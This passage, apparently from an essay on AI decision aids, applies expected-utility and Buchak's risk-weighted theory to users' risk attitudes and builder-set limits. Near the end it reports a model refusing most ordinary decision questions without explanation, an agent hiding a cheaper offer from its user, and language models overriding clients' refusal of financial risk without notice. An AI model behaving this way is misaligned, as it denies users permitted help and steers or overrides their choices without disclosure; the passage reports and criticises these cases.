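The parent may be willing to take large risks, but only the conservative portfolio's largest loss was small enough to leave the tuition money intact. The capacity to absorb losses, however, only sets an upper limit on risk. A wealthy client who hates losses has no reason to choose the aggressive portfolio just because they could afford its losses.

An aid that applied the parent's utility function to complete outcomes, including unpaid tuition, would not need a separate check on capacity. But the check is useful because people usually answer questions about investment risk without thinking through such consequences.

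Capacity can also involve a value judgment. The parent may be content for the student to borrow if the investments do badly, and a parent who accepts this does not have to treat the tuition as a fixed obligation. The builder should therefore ask the user which payments must be protected, then calculate how large a loss would endanger them. This requires private information, and *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health advice from language models, strongly opposes giving AI companies people's financial, criminal and mental health details. An aid could collect less of this information by asking only for the largest loss the user can afford, but then it couldn't check the answer.

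### Users whose choices break expected utility

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe expected utility as requiring risk neutrality, because they use "utility" to mean how much a person values an outcome. In multiattribute utility theory, the utility function also reflects risk attitude, so the theory can represent an ordinary risk-averse user, though not the choices that the economist Maurice Allais studied in 1953.

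| Gamble | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. If $0 has a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of a, then preferring A to B means that a is greater than 0.89a + 0.10, so 0.11a is greater than 0.10. Preferring D to C means that 0.11a is less than 0.10, so no utility function allows both preferences.

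Defenders of expected utility argue that these users have made a mistake, since rational choice requires following the theory's principles and people who follow them do better in the long run. On this view, an aid should show the user the contradiction and ask them to reconsider. But the theory doesn't determine which choice to change. In a Global Priorities Institute seminar on *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma made the same point about people whose attitudes to small and large gambles conflict. If the builder picks which answer to correct, the resulting risk attitude is partly the builder's.

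### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak argues that these choices can be rational. Two people may value every outcome equally and agree on the probabilities, yet one may think it more important to guarantee something decent than to have a chance of something excellent. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents this with a risk function r. List the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The value of a gamble is

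u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …,

where p₂ is the chance of getting at least the second-worst outcome, p₃ is the chance of getting at least the third-worst, and so on. The user is sure of at least the worst outcome, and r determines how much each chance of something better counts. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that aren't certain count for less, so the user is more cautious.

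For the patient who values each year of life equally, let r(p) = p². The risky treatment's worst outcome is a loss of 18 years, which the patient has a 90 percent chance of avoiding. The treatment's value is therefore −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42, which is worse than the safe treatment's −2. The patient should choose the safe treatment, although the risky one has the smaller average loss.

The same risk function accounts for the Allais choices. If $1 million has a utility of 0.5, A is worth 0.500 and B 0.495, while C is worth 0.006 and D 0.010.

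One objection is that, under the theory, people can be averse to tossing a coin between two options they like equally. Someone who values each dollar the same and has this risk function finds a sure $25 as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. But they value a coin toss between those two options at only $18.75. Defenders of expected utility see this as irrational. A defender of Buchak can reply that the toss adds another chance of ending up with less than $25, which this person wants to avoid.

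### Consequences for multiattribute utility

Suppose a builder asks this person only about coin flips and assumes they follow expected utility. Their answers produce a sharply curved utility function, which implies that a 90 percent chance of $100 is worth about $59 to them. By their own risk function, it is worth $81, so the aid would wrongly advise them to take a sure $70 instead.

The trade-off method avoids this mistake because the weights cancel out. It would show that the person values each dollar equally. A builder who regards the weights as an error would then value the gamble at its average, $90. A builder who accepts Buchak's view would ask more questions to find r and value it at $81. Both builders can use the same utility function but apply it to gambles differently.

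Buchak's view also changes how the aid handles several attributes. Suppose the knee patient values relief from pain and stiffness separately, with both scaling constants equal to 0.5. Under expected utility, an even chance of fixing both problems or neither is as good as fixing one of them at random. With r(p) = p², the first gamble is worth 0.25 and the second 0.50. The patient would therefore fail the usual test for additivity even though the two attributes don't interact. The aid also couldn't average each attribute separately, as Thurston and Tian's system did, because the weights r produces depend on how complete outcomes rank.

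A builder doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute for every user. The aid can calculate its recommendation both ways and show the user the choice only when the results differ, as they do for the patient choosing between the safe and risky treatments. That patient could then see that the safe treatment means losing 0.2 more years on average than the risky one but rules out losing 18, and decide whether the guarantee is worth the difference.

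### Stating the builder's limits openly

As a compromise between a proxy and an off-the-shelf tool, the builder can state its limits as constraints and let the user's utility function rank the remaining options. Thurston and Tian's rebuilt system used technical rules in the same way. This lets the builder block reckless options without writing a false dislike of them into the user's utility function.

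Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that how much a builder limits users' choices still depends on the builder's own attitude to risk. In the earlier choice between radiation and surgery with a 10 percent risk of immediate death, a rule against treatments with more than a 5 percent risk of immediate death would exclude surgery. The rule would reduce a risk-neutral patient's life expectancy by 1.3 years but would not affect a patient who preferred radiation anyway.

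The aid can reveal this loss by showing the user the best option that each limit removed. The loss will often be small. Schwab's most aggressive portfolio has 80 percent in stocks. Under the market assumptions used earlier for the Canadian investors, that limit costs a client with $100,000 whose best share in stocks is 100 percent about $120 a year. A builder could defend it more easily than the limit on surgery.

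Current models don't always explain their limits. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of Mikaelson and colleagues' questions that they left it out of their main analysis. When asked to choose for a human, with no consequence stated, it refused 69 percent of the time, and its safety filter gave no reason. On a question about an AI's autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1 percent when the sure option was. A user who gets such a refusal can't tell what the limit is or whether rephrasing the question would avoid it.

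Even a complete list of limits can leave some preferences hidden. An expert's caution may look like a technical fact, as when the expert says a plastic "can't be ready" by a deadline. The builder also chooses which options to consider and how to describe them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) identifies both choices as ways an AI system can steer a decision. The company that provides an agent may use them for its own benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an agent that doesn't tell its user about a cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

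The builder should therefore say whom each limit protects, since that affects whether the user should be able to remove it. Limits that protect other people should stay in place whatever the user prefers. Limits based on capacity should change when the user's finances do. If a limit protects only the user, there is a strong case for letting the user remove it after a clear warning. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make, and people are usually entitled to choose how much of their own savings to risk. By this standard, when language models raised the recommended stock share from 4 to 22 percent for clients who had refused all financial risk, the recommendations should at least have included a notice that they overrode the clients' answer.
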